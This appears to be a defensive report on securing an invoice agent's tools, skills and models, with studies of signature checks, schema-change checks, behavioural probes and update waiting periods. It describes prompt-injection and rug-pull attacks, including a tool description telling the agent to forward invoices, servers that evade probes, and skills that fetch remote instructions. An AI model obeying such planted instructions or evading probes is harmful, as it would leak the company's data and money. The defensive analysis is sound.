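1. The supplier puts the name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions into one definition and signs it with a private key.
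2. The client checks the signature with the supplier's public key. It can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or invalid.
3. The client looks up the version that the user last approved. A newer version needs fresh approval. So does the same version number with different content, which the client also logs as tampering.
4. After approval, the client stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

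Signatures make it much harder to pass off a copied tool as the original. They would have exposed `postmark-mcp` to any client that expected Postmark's key. They offer less protection against the supplier itself, which can sign whatever it likes. In one of the paper's examples, a wallpaper tool's supplier rewrites the server code to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload them, while the tool still identifies itself as version 1.0. ETDI lets a definition include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts. But the supplier can add the search without changing the contract, so the old signature remains valid. Preventing the upload would require another control, such as blocking access to the documents folder.

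Bhatt and colleagues also suggest a policy engine that checks each call against its context, including earlier actions. For the invoice agent, a policy could block the scheduling of payments in any session where the agent has changed a supplier's bank details. Suppliers and client developers would have to adopt the whole scheme together, and somebody would have to keep the signing keys safe, whereas a company can pin definitions today on its own.

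### Deciding whether a schema change widens authority

A full pin treats a corrected spelling mistake and a dangerous new argument alike, so owners would benefit from a check that separates them. The compatibility check many developers already have is the wrong test, because it accepts any update that keeps every old call working. For example, Desktop Commander is an MCP server that runs commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument, `shell`, which could be any string. Every old call still worked, but the agent could now choose which program interpreted its commands, and a rule that allows only safe commands in one interpreter may allow unsafe ones in another.

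*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) calls an argument authority-bearing if its value can change the target of an action, the destination of data, the account that acts or the way code runs. Examples include `shell` and a web address to which a tool sends results, but not a page number or a search filter.

Let S be the approved schema, S′ the new one, and [S] the set of calls that S accepts. K is the set of authority-bearing arguments, together with any undeclared fields the schema lets through. π_K[S] is the set of value combinations that K can take across all accepted calls. The two tests are then:

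```text
Compatibility:      [S] ⊆ [S′]
Non-amplification:  π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]
```

A new schema is compatible if it accepts everything the old one did, and non-amplifying if it allows no authority-bearing values that the old one ruled out. An update can easily pass one test and fail the other, because the first limits what the update can remove and the second limits what it can add.

When a call omits an argument, SchemaCaps uses the default value stated in the schema. If there is none, it uses ⊥, meaning the server sets the value. The Desktop Commander update expanded the possible values of `shell` from only ⊥ to ⊥ or any string. The new set is not contained in the old one, so the change fails the check and the owner has to decide whether to approve it.

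When a server publishes a new definition, the SchemaCaps program goes through these steps:

1. If the server's identity has changed, it suspends the tool.
2. If someone has reclassified an approved argument as harmless, it suspends the tool.
3. If the annotations now describe a riskier tool, for example one that is no longer read-only, it suspends the tool.
4. If the input schema is identical, it keeps the approval, even if the description has changed.
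5. If the old schema links arguments in ways that the program cannot check one by one, it suspends the tool. Suppose a schema required either `id` or `full_path`, and the update requires neither. Each could already be absent on its own, but only the new schema accepts a call without both.
6. It compares every argument that nobody has marked as harmless. It suspends the tool if, for example, the range of values has grown, a default has changed, a required argument has become optional, or the schema has begun to accept undeclared fields.
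7. If nothing has failed, it stores the new hash and writes a signed record.

The owner of a suspended tool can approve the new version, restrict the values the agent may send, or refuse. By default the program treats every argument as authority-bearing, so a supplier gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding name. To reduce the number of approval requests, an organisation can list arguments it considers harmless.

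Every automatic approval keeps the agent within the set of values its owner approved, so a long series of updates cannot gradually widen that set. Ameur and colleagues proved this with the proof assistant Coq. This property addresses one form of drift toward insecurity, at least for changes that appear in the schema. The proof assumes that each comparison is correct, but the program that makes the comparisons has been harder to get right. In a benchmark of artificial changes, an earlier version let through 27 of the 330 that added authority. The corrected version let through none of these, and none of 333 in a second set.

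This check would miss a weakness in the bank's `schedule_payment` tool. Its schema, shown earlier, lists `supplier_id` and `amount` but doesn't forbid other fields. The bank could later declare an optional `beneficiary_iban` field, which would let the agent pay an account outside the supplier register. By the definitions above, this would add no authority, because the approved schema already accepted any extra field. Marsh should therefore ask the bank to add one line to the schema, `"additionalProperties": false`, which forbids undeclared fields, before she approves it.

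### How many re-approvals each rule requires

Ameur and colleagues applied the competing rules to 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed from one release to the next. Of these, 580 were compatible with old calls, and 412 of the 580 widened what the tool accepted by adding an argument, extending a range of values or allowing undeclared fields.

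Most of the 412 were probably harmless. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of arguments by hand, the third settled their disagreements, and they concluded that at least 76 changes added or widened an authority-bearing argument. These changes were concentrated in a few servers. Of the 84 that a simpler search by argument name had flagged, 62 came from two servers, one of which added file-path arguments to 37 tools. The sample consists of official servers and popular packages, so it can't show how common such changes are across MCP.

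| Rule | Re-approvals on existing tools | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | Only changes outside the definition |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | New descriptions and titles |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | New descriptions, and schema changes that add no authority |
| Compatibility | 617 | Any schema change that keeps old calls valid, including the 412 that widened something |

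Every rule also requires approval for the 907 new tools. SchemaCaps needed 28 more re-approvals than the compatibility rule and stopped all 412 widenings. The number of re-approvals depends heavily on the supplier. The full pin led to an average of 8.3 per update of a third-party server and 0.3 per update of an official one, while SchemaCaps led to 2.7 and 0.1. An owner can review all the changed tools in a release together, but people who receive many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

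SchemaCaps saves less over a full pin than it appears to, because it ignores descriptions, which the model relies on to decide what to do. A hostile server could add a sentence telling the agent to forward each invoice to an outside address, and the tool would stay approved. In the pilot, 807 of the full pin's 2,004 re-approvals concerned only a description or title. Combining SchemaCaps with a pin on those two fields would therefore require at least about 1,450 re-approvals, a saving of at most 28% rather than 68%. That may still be worthwhile for a server with dozens of tools. For three payment tools, a full pin is simpler, and the combination would save few re-approvals.

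The SchemaCaps prototype sits between the client and the server and adds about half a millisecond to each call. A decision on a changed tool typically took 22 milliseconds, and 10.5 seconds at worst. The prototype handles only servers that run on the same machine as the client, so the company would have to adapt it for the bank's server.

### What current clients do

Ameur and colleagues also examined eight clients, development kits and scanners at the end of September 2026. They built a server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session. The new version kept the same name and description but dropped a restriction to one folder and added an argument, `webhookUrl`, for sending data to a web address. They ran four products against this server, read the source code of a fifth and relied on documentation for the rest.

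| Product | When an approved tool's schema widens |
|---|---|
| MCP development kits for TypeScript and Python (two products) | The agent can use the new version without approval |
| Vercel AI SDK | The same, unless the developer turns on drift detection, which reports the change |
| VS Code | The old approval carries over, because it is tied to the tool's name |
| Claude Code | The client loads the new version, and permission rules match tool names (from documentation) |
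| mcp-scan | No warning: its pin covered only the description, and later versions dropped it |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Not determined |

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined requires a new approval for the widened tool. Client software changes quickly, so an organisation should repeat the test on its own version. Marsh's IT department, which runs the accounting server, can do this in minutes by adding a harmless argument to one tool and checking whether anybody receives an approval request.

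### Testing behaviour behind an unchanged definition

A version number is weak evidence of which code is running. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports a case in which a server fixed to a single release ran with 15 different sets of underlying packages in five weeks. The company doesn't have the code for the bank's and the software vendor's servers, so it can only call their tools and examine the responses.

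*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. When an organisation approves a tool, a program generates up to 512 valid inputs from the tool's schema, including extreme values and different combinations of optional fields. It calls the tool with each input and stores the responses as a reference bank. Before storing a response, it removes fields that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the rest in a standard order.

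To check the tool later, the program secretly picks m inputs from the bank, calls the current tool on each and compares the response with the stored one. Each comparison gives a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), so a response with one wrong field out of many falls in between. The tool's distance from the reference is the average over the m inputs.

ProbeID was designed for an agent that may find several tools with the same description in a public registry, only one of them genuine. It picks the tool closest to the reference, but abstains if even that tool is too far from the reference or if the two closest are too similar to tell apart. The software that called ProbeID can then refuse the tool call or refer it to a person. When only one tool is on offer, as with the bank's server, ProbeID checks only whether that tool is too far from the reference.

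### How many probes are enough

The paper gives a bound on the number of probes:

```text
m > (2/γ²) · log(2(n + k)/δ)
```

Here n + k is the number of candidate tools: n registered tools plus up to k impostors. The margin γ is how much further every wrong tool is from the reference than the genuine one, on average. δ is the acceptable probability of picking a wrong tool, and the logarithm is natural. Take a margin of 0.5, nine candidates and a 5% risk of error:

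```text
2/γ²          = 2/0.25       = 8
2(n + k)/δ    = 2 × 9/0.05   = 360
log 360       ≈ 5.886
8 × 5.886     ≈ 47.1         so m = 48
```

With 48 probes, the closest candidate is the right one with at least 95% probability. Testing all nine candidates takes 432 calls. The number of probes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates to 18 raises it to 53. Halving the margin quadruples the number of probes needed.

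The guarantee holds only under several assumptions:

- The genuine tool is among the candidates.
- The stored responses came from a trustworthy version.
- Every wrong candidate really differs by the stated margin on the kind of inputs in the bank.
- The program picks probes at random, and one call doesn't affect the response to the next.

In practice nobody knows an attack's margin in advance, so the bound is better read as describing which differences a given number of probes can reliably detect.

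It also applies to a program that always picks the closest tool. With the abstention rule, 48 probes still keep the risk of a wrong choice below 5%, but the program may often abstain. The paper's second theorem requires 189 probes to guarantee an answer with the same margin and risk. The invoice agent's case, with one tool under a known name, needs fewer probes. For a tool that normally answers identically, 30 probes give at least a 95% chance of refusing a replacement that differs by 0.5. A full bank of 512 probes lowers the detectable difference to 0.12.

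### How well probes work in practice

Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks that used tools from four servers. They then replaced those servers with versions that kept the same tool definitions but returned some wrong values. Without checks, 93 of the 1,476 calls they could verify returned a wrong value, and 15 of the 16 tasks received at least one. With ProbeID using the full bank, 20 of 1,159 calls returned a wrong value, affecting nine tasks, and the check refused another 102 calls. It refused no calls to the genuine servers. The benchmark scored every task as successful in all conditions, so the problem would again not have shown up in completion rates.

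The 20 remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behaviour. One tool works on a stored table of numbers, but the probes named a table that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error message. The other takes complicated nested requests, for which the program could generate only seven different inputs. More random probes would not have helped in either case, so somebody who knows the tool would have to write better ones.

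Exact comparison counts any difference as a complete mismatch, so it reacts more strongly than the graded distance when one field in a long response is wrong. In a separate run, it left 22 wrong values in eight tasks but needed only 8,412 probe calls, compared with 126,428 for the graded distance. It suits tools that give the same answer every time, but raises more false alarms for tools whose answers normally vary.

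The same researchers also followed 59 tools on 16 published servers, repeating the same probes eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their normal variation, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Three were weather tools that returned new content. One recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its distance from the reference rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55. The other three changed their error messages after reinstalling the same version brought in a different underlying library. None of the changes showed any sign of malice. A study that follows only registry descriptions, as one 89-day study did, could not have observed them.

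Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied a more practical check, exact comparison with up to 32 probes, to the final round, and it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one stored probe, which is too few for the rule to reject a tool. Ten of the tools that looked perfectly stable had answered every probe with an error. An owner should therefore check how many useful probes each tool has.

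Probes execute the tool, so sending them to a tool that writes data or moves money is dangerous. They can also change the tool's state. The researchers tested a counter that adds to a running total with each call. When they reused one session, even the genuine tool no longer matched its own reference, and ProbeID abstained every time. When they started a fresh copy for each test, ProbeID identified the genuine tool every time. Tools that write data therefore need a resettable test environment.

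### What none of these checks detects

`postmark-mcp` would have passed all three checks. According to Koi, its definition didn't change, and an agent that sent an email received the usual confirmation. *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026) quotes security specialist Riyaz Walikar's warning that a changed tool can send health records or passwords elsewhere "and still return a perfectly normal response". If the company runs the server, it can restrict which addresses the server may contact. It can also check records that the tool doesn't produce, such as email logs, which Koi advises users of the package to search for blind copies. If the supplier runs the server, the company can't see where its data goes next, so its main protection is to send less of it.

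Rare differences are also hard to catch. If a replacement gives the correct answer to 99% of inputs, there is about a 62% chance that all 48 random probes will match. An attacker who can recognise probes is even harder to detect, because they can answer the probes correctly and misbehave only on real work. Selecting probes secretly helps until the attacker has observed most of the bank. The researchers did not test servers that can distinguish probes from real traffic.

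The program hides some differences when it tidies the responses. ProbeID's standard list of ignored fields includes `date` and `id`. Ignoring these fields is sensible for a web search but risky for invoices, where a wrong date can lead to a late or early payment. The company should write its own list for each tool.

### Checks for the invoice agent

Marsh first has to decide which tools only read data. The permissions of the agent's accounts are better evidence of this than the suppliers' annotations, which she shouldn't rely on. According to a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients should assume that a tool without annotations can write and destroy data, but many servers leave annotations out and clients differ in how strictly they apply the assumption.

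For the read-only tools, such as those that search the mailbox and look up orders, the company could pin the descriptions and annotations and apply the wider-authority test to the input schemas. It would also run about 30 probes a night on each tool, using test orders and messages that nobody edits, and check that the results match the stored references exactly. Someone should write a few of these probes by hand to catch changes like the software vendor's June extension of the mail search to archived mailboxes, which no hash would reveal if the description stayed the same. For example, the company could place a message with an unusual phrase in an archived mailbox and store the empty search result as the reference. If the tool later finds the message, its access has grown. A mismatch on this probe should raise an alarm by itself, because one failure in 30 gives an average distance of only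 0.03, far below the rule's limit of about 0.25.

For the three payment tools, the company should pin the whole definition, including the output schema and annotations. Any change suspends the tool until Marsh or Okafor approves it, and until then the clerks schedule payments by hand. Three tools will generate few approval requests. The tools that mark invoices as matched, file documents or forward cases also write data and should follow the same rule.

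Nobody should send probes to the live `schedule_payment` tool. If the bank provides a test environment, the IT department can run the probes there before Marsh approves a new version, although the live service may run different code. The company should also compare every payment on the bank's statement with the purchase order and the supplier's approved account details, without using the agent's tools. If the bank has no test environment, this comparison is the only check on what the payment tool does, and it finds a wrong payment only after the money has left the account.

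## Updating skills, plugins and packages

The invoice agent's two skills are files on the company's own machine, unlike the bank's and the software vendor's tools. The company can read every line of the skills and decide when a new version takes effect, so it needs a policy for updates.

### What an update can change

A skill is a folder whose main file, `SKILL.md`, contains a name and description followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and data. In *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), Huang, Cao and colleagues examined 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that nearly all contained task instructions, but only 14.6% contained scripts. A plugin can combine skills with settings and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. A package is ordinary software that a script or an MCP server needs, and it may require other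 packages.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Skill Evolution* that agents load a skill in stages. The parts of a single update therefore take effect at different times.

| Part | When a change reaches the agent |
|---|---|
| Name and description | At the start of the next session, when the agent learns which skills it has |
| Instructions in `SKILL.md` | The next time the agent activates the skill |
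| Scripts and reference documents | When the agent next runs or reads them |
| Packages | During installation if they include an install script, otherwise when a program loads them |
| Content at a web address that the skill names | Whenever the owner of the address changes it, without any update |

Changes to a skill's text deserve as much attention as changes to its scripts. Wang and colleagues compared old and new versions of real skills to which maintainers had added a rule, such as an instruction to run a particular command. On 80 tasks where the rule applied, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action 62% of the time with the old version and 81% with the new one. In simpler tests with single answers, older and newer models gained about equally. Of 2,608 revised skills, 55% had gained or lost at least one rule or step, so a reviewer who reads only the scripts will miss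 many of the changes that affect an agent's behaviour.

### Automatic updates or fixed versions

An agent that updates automatically receives a bad release as quickly as a good one. Automatic updates of `postmark-mcp`, the email package described earlier, would have replaced the harmless version 1.0.15 with the backdoored 1.0.16. A company that had pinned 1.0.15 would not have installed the backdoor.

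Pinning, however, preserves known flaws. According to the security company Rapid7, versions of the code editor Cursor before 3.0.0 could run hook commands from a project's settings file without asking the user. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version for stability would have kept that flaw.

A pin also protects only if the software enforces it. In September 2026 the security firm AIR disclosed a flaw in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that the files they received matched it. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that another agent, OpenClaw, lets users switch off signature checks on plugins altogether. These weaknesses are a good reason for the company's nightly comparison to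 hash the skill files itself rather than rely on the version the agent displays.

### Three harmful releases

The developer of `postmark-mcp` uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the harmful version on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). On these dates, all fifteen clean versions came out within about two days, although Koi describes the tool as having become part of developers' daily work over those versions. A high version number is therefore poor evidence of a long record. OSV's public database entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the package as malicious on 26 September, nine days after the harmful release.

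A case from July 2026 took longer to discover. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to one person who copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By 5 July, unchanged copies of Paperclip's skills from that organisation had appeared on the marketplace skills.sh. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to seven folders. The guide contained a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server, which searched for passwords and keys. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

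That same day the skills reached eighth place on the marketplace's list of trending skills. Zenity Labs found them late on 1 August, and skills.sh and GitHub removed them on 2 August. By then the marketplace displayed more than 1.7 million installs across the family, but this figure counts repeated installs and is a poor measure of how many people the attack reached.

In the most recent case, on 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The copies on Anthropic's own channels were clean. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the tampered extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a connection that an attacker could use to return.

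The table applies three waiting periods to these cases, assuming that the company checks for warnings when the period ends and refuses the release if it finds one.

| Incident | Time from harmful release to warning or removal | 1-day wait | 14-day wait | 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | 9 days | Too short | Enough | Enough |
| Paperclip skills | 22 days | Too short | Too short | Enough |
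| Claude Code extension in Cursor | About 11 hours | Enough | Enough | Enough |

The right waiting period depends on how closely other people inspect the registry. The attacker in the Paperclip case also published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks. But both packages still had downloads until 26 July, days after the warnings, so waiting does little good unless somebody checks for warnings before installing.

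Security companies can find bad releases without relying only on victims to notice something wrong. Zenity Labs found the skills by running a large batch of them in a test environment, and Koi says its own scanner flagged `postmark-mcp`. The possibility that nobody would find a bad release if everybody waited is more of a concern for obscure extensions that no security company examines.

The same rule should cover first installations. In February 2026, Koi counted 824 malicious skills on the marketplace ClawHub, which had grown to more than 10,700 skills. If a company installs one of the malicious skills on the day it appears and pins that version, it will keep running the malicious code.

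### Waiting, testing in stages and urgent fixes

Skills tend to change in bursts. In the histories that Huang and colleagues collected, 83.1% of successive changes came within a week of the previous one. If every new release restarted a 30-day wait, the company might never update an active skill. It should count each release's age separately and install the newest one that is at least 30 days old.

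A staged rollout starts with a few agents or a small part of the work. It is good at catching ordinary faults, such as a tax skill that misreads one country's invoices, but it offers little protection against theft. The Paperclip malware's loader ran once per working folder, hid its errors and deleted the downloaded program after a minute, so the first machine in a rollout would have had its keys stolen without showing any fault. The first stage should therefore use test data and no real credentials, and somebody should log its outgoing connections.

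Waiting is dangerous when a release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about, so the policy needs an emergency path. The word "security" in a release note is not enough to justify using that path. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners before and after each of 876 changes that they had classified as security improvements.

| Scanner | Fewer serious findings | No change | More serious findings |
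|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 15.2% | 72.3% | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 10.8% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

Some of the unchanged cases may be real improvements that the scanners can't recognise. But a maintainer's good intentions are weak evidence that a release is safer, and an attacker can write the same release note. The company should let a release skip the wait only if somebody other than the publisher has issued an advisory that names the installed version and a flaw an attacker could reach in this agent. Someone should still review the differences and run the tests. Until then, the owner can switch off the affected skill, which is usually quicker than any update.

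### Reviewing the differences

Reviewing the differences between versions could have exposed both the added line in `postmark-mcp` and the Paperclip setup guide, which contained a command to download and run unseen code. The useful comparison for the tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace would have been with the copy on Anthropic's own channel.

Reviewers can start with new commands, files and web addresses, which most updates don't add. Wang and colleagues compared the first and last versions of each revised skill and found more shell commands in 12% of them and more file paths in 18%. Their program missed most references that weren't marked as code, so the true shares are probably higher. A company's own search should cover plain prose too, since an agent can follow a command whether or not it is marked as code.

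Pinning or reviewing a skill does not cover content that the skill fetches while it runs. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how the security firm AIR placed a harmless skill in popular marketplaces in June 2026 and then changed the content behind a link in it. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill had passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and that AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached 26,000 agents. Criminals have also used this method. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes skills that sent Mac users through text-sharing sites, where the attackers could replace the malware without editing the skill.

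The simplest defence is to refuse any skill that fetches instructions or code from outside. If the linked content is useful, the company can store a reviewed copy with the skill and hash both together.

### SkillGuard: noticing when a fixed skill goes stale

A pinned skill can stop working even if nobody edits it, because the services and packages it depends on keep changing. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built SkillGuard to detect such changes before the skill fails. They treat each testable assumption in a skill, such as a package's version or a service's address, as a contract between the skill and its environment.

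The difficulty is to tell which values matter. Suppose the invoice agent's matching skill contains an instruction to fetch orders with the filter `status=open`, and a comment that its author tested it on release 2025.2 of the accounting software. The vendor then publishes release 2026.1 and renames the filter to `state=open`. Both values in the skill are now out of date, but only the filter affects the agent's work. SkillGuard tries to make this distinction before it looks for changes:

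1. It searches the skill for 15 kinds of pattern, such as web addresses, version numbers, imported packages and command options.
2. A language model turns the results, and any assumptions it finds in the prose, into records. Each record has a type, a value, the passage it came from, and a role. The role is "operational" if the skill depends on the value and "incidental" if it doesn't. A skill typically produces 15 to 40 records.
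3. SkillGuard discards the incidental records.
4. It compares the rest with a list of known changes, each with a type, an old value, a new value and a source.

It raises an alarm if a record and a change meet this condition:

```text
the record is operational
AND the two types are compatible
AND the record's value and the change's old value
    - are the same, or one contains the other
    - OR share at least two meaningful words
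    - OR share one word, where the types permit it
```

In the example, the filter matches the vendor's change and raises an alarm, while the comment was already excluded. Without a list of known changes, SkillGuard checks the records against live sources such as package registries and responses from web addresses. Assumptions that no public source can confirm may go unchecked.

Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs that each match a skill with a change or a harmless variation. It contains 174 changes that a language model proposed and others checked, 107 real changes from package registries and changelogs, and 599 controls in which nothing important changed. In 250 of the controls, a value changed but the skill didn't depend on it. The table compares methods by precision (the share of alarms that were right), recall (the share of real changes found) and false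 alarms on harmless cases.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Automated checks of every value | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Scan for outdated packages | 80% | 11% | 10% |
| Contract extraction in a single pass | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with its best model | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| Running the whole skill (simulated) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

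The false-alarm rate of zero is well supported, since SkillGuard raised no false alarms on 599 controls, which puts the true rate on such cases below about 0.6%. The 76% recall is much less certain, because the breakdown by type for the best model covers only 42 changes, of which it found 32, and recall fell as low as 24% with another model. In that breakdown, SkillGuard found every changed address and version but only three of five changes to data formats, which matter a good deal to a skill that reads invoices.

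Results were weaker on live sources. Of 49 real skills, 22 had at least one confirmed change. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, for a precision of 86% and a recall of 55%. Reviewers later decided that the other two alarms were also correct. One was about a documentation page that had moved, although Fan and colleagues give a documentation redirect as an example of a change that may be harmless. People evidently disagree about which values a skill depends on, so the false-alarm rate depends partly on who judges the alarms.

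SkillGuard can also ask a language model to repair the skill. The model succeeded in 25 of 32 cases when given the failed contract, and in 2 of 20 when told only that the skill was stale. Given a plain description of the change, it succeeded in 12 of 20, and the samples are too small to show that contracts work better than such descriptions. A repair counted as successful mainly if the new value had replaced the old one, which doesn't prove that the skill works. No repair succeeded for the three changes to login methods.

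For the invoice agent, a weekly SkillGuard run could alert Marsh when a pinned skill needs attention. SkillGuard doesn't check for malicious code. It may also miss a stale skill, so the company should regularly test each skill on invoices with known answers. A repaired skill is a new version and needs the same review as any other.

### Extensions that nobody maintains

*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that most of the software-engineering skills it examined on ClawHub stopped changing after their first release, including 969 with a single version. Frequent releases don't necessarily mean a skill is well maintained, because some of the long version histories consisted of repeated releases with no real change.

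A skill that no longer receives updates may be complete. It becomes a problem when it needs a correction and nobody responds. The owner should then replace the skill, remove it, or find a colleague to maintain the company's copy. If no colleague can read and repair the code, keeping the skill is a poor choice, even if it works well today.

A new publisher can also take over an abandoned name. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that Koi found several AI code editors recommending extensions that did not exist in the registry they used. An attacker could have claimed those names and supplied the recommended extensions. The company should stop accepting updates from an abandoned source. If a release appears after a long gap, the company should treat the publisher as unknown, even if the name is the same.

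### One update of the tax-field skill

The invoice agent's tax-field skill comes from a public registry and is at version 0.9. The company has just bought a Polish subsidiary, and the skill can't yet read Polish tax fields. The company's policy for public skills is a 30-day wait.

**On 3 August**, the registry lists version 1.0. The agent keeps using 0.9 while the IT department downloads the new files without running them and computes their hash. The release note mentions Polish tax fields and "security improvements". Marsh finds no independent advisory about version 0.9, so the emergency path doesn't apply. Clerks will process the Polish invoices by hand until September.

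**5 August.** An engineer compares the versions:

```diff
  Tax-field skill (public registry, same publisher)
- version 0.9, files 27fa
+ version 1.0, files b41e
+ SKILL.md: 14 new lines on Polish tax fields
+ read_fields.py: recognises Polish tax numbers
+ rates.md: instruction to fetch current tax rates from a web address
  new packages: none
```

The instruction in `rates.md` is a reason to refuse the release as published. Whoever controls the address could later replace the rates with other instructions. The skill also has no network access, so the download would fail and the agent might guess a rate. The engineer makes a company copy with a table of rates that the tax department has checked. The engineer then has to maintain this copy and compare it with the publisher's later releases.

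On 12 August, the engineer tests the copy on 400 old invoices with known tax fields, on a machine without real credentials. Most are not Polish, because Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes apply a new rule where it isn't needed. The agent uses the Polish format on two German invoices. The engineer narrows the instruction, repeats the whole test and finds no further errors.

When the wait ends on 2 September, the IT department finds no warning about version 1.0 and confirms that the publisher hasn't withdrawn it. Marsh signs a new baseline that allows the company's copy of version 1.0 for Polish invoices only and requires a clerk to confirm every result before payment. All other invoices still go through version 0.9.

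**9 September.** The clerks have corrected nothing, so Marsh signs a baseline that extends the copy to all invoices. The IT department keeps the version 0.9 files in case the agent has to return to them.

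## Replacing the model and detecting unannounced changes to it

The company can keep an old version of a skill indefinitely because it has the files, but the supplier of a hosted model decides when to retire it. The supplier can also change the model, or the machines that run it, while keeping the same name. The company can plan a replacement for a retiring model because the retirement has a date, but it can detect an unannounced change only by testing the model regularly.

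### Notice before a retirement

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Its preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. According to Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026), Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for its stable models and promises at least two weeks' notice for previews. Actual notice is sometimes shorter than these policies suggest.

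| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |

A model's retirement date can also depend on where a company buys it. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set separate retirement dates for Claude models, and Anthropic advises cloud customers not to rely on an email from it.

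Emails about retirements are a weak safeguard. Kim says the notice goes to the account that created the key, which may belong to a contractor. He also found several developers who had learned of a retirement from an error message. A program can check for retirements more reliably. For example, the invoice agent's nightly comparison could read the optional `shutdown_date` field in OpenAI's list of models and report the date to Marsh and Okafor. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by key and model, which helps them find forgotten agents that still call an old model.

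### How late developers replace retired models

Kim searched GitHub for code changes in which developers moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and returned 22,555 changes, of which 5,139 matched an official retirement. Two coders independently labelled a sample of 300 and agreed closely on most questions. They judged only 62% to be genuine migrations, and many of the others just updated lists of models or documentation. After weighting the results to account for this, Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

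A late change to the code does not always mean that a product had stopped working. Some applications were probably idle, and some suppliers may have kept answering requests after the official shutdown date. The coders classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a live product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that about a third of all migrations repaired a broken product after the deadline. Only 27% of late changes came within a month of the shutdown, and 55% came within three months.

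Longer notice goes with fewer late migrations. In Kim's regression, doubling the notice multiplies the odds of a late migration by about 0.39. Much of this relationship seems to depend on one case, OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice and only 13% late migrations. It was a programming interface rather than a model, so developers had to rewrite code and had more reason to plan. In the four retirements with about six months' notice, between 59% and 97% of migrations were late, compared with 79% to 97% for notices of 60 to 76 days. These ranges overlap heavily, so six months' notice evidently doesn't help much if developers don't act on it.

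In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the application's error handling hid the failure by returning an apology, an empty result or some other ordinary-looking answer. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the invoice agent's software turned a failed request into "no invoices found", suppliers would go unpaid and no alarm would go off. A failed call to the model should stop the agent and alert its owner.

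Agents need larger code changes than simpler applications when their model is replaced. The median migration added 6 lines in 2 files for applications that only send prompts, but 63 lines in 5 files for those that call tools. Fine-tuned applications, whose developers had trained the model further on their own examples, needed 693 lines in 14 files. Fine-tuned OpenAI models also retire with their base model, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs through the self-serve platform.

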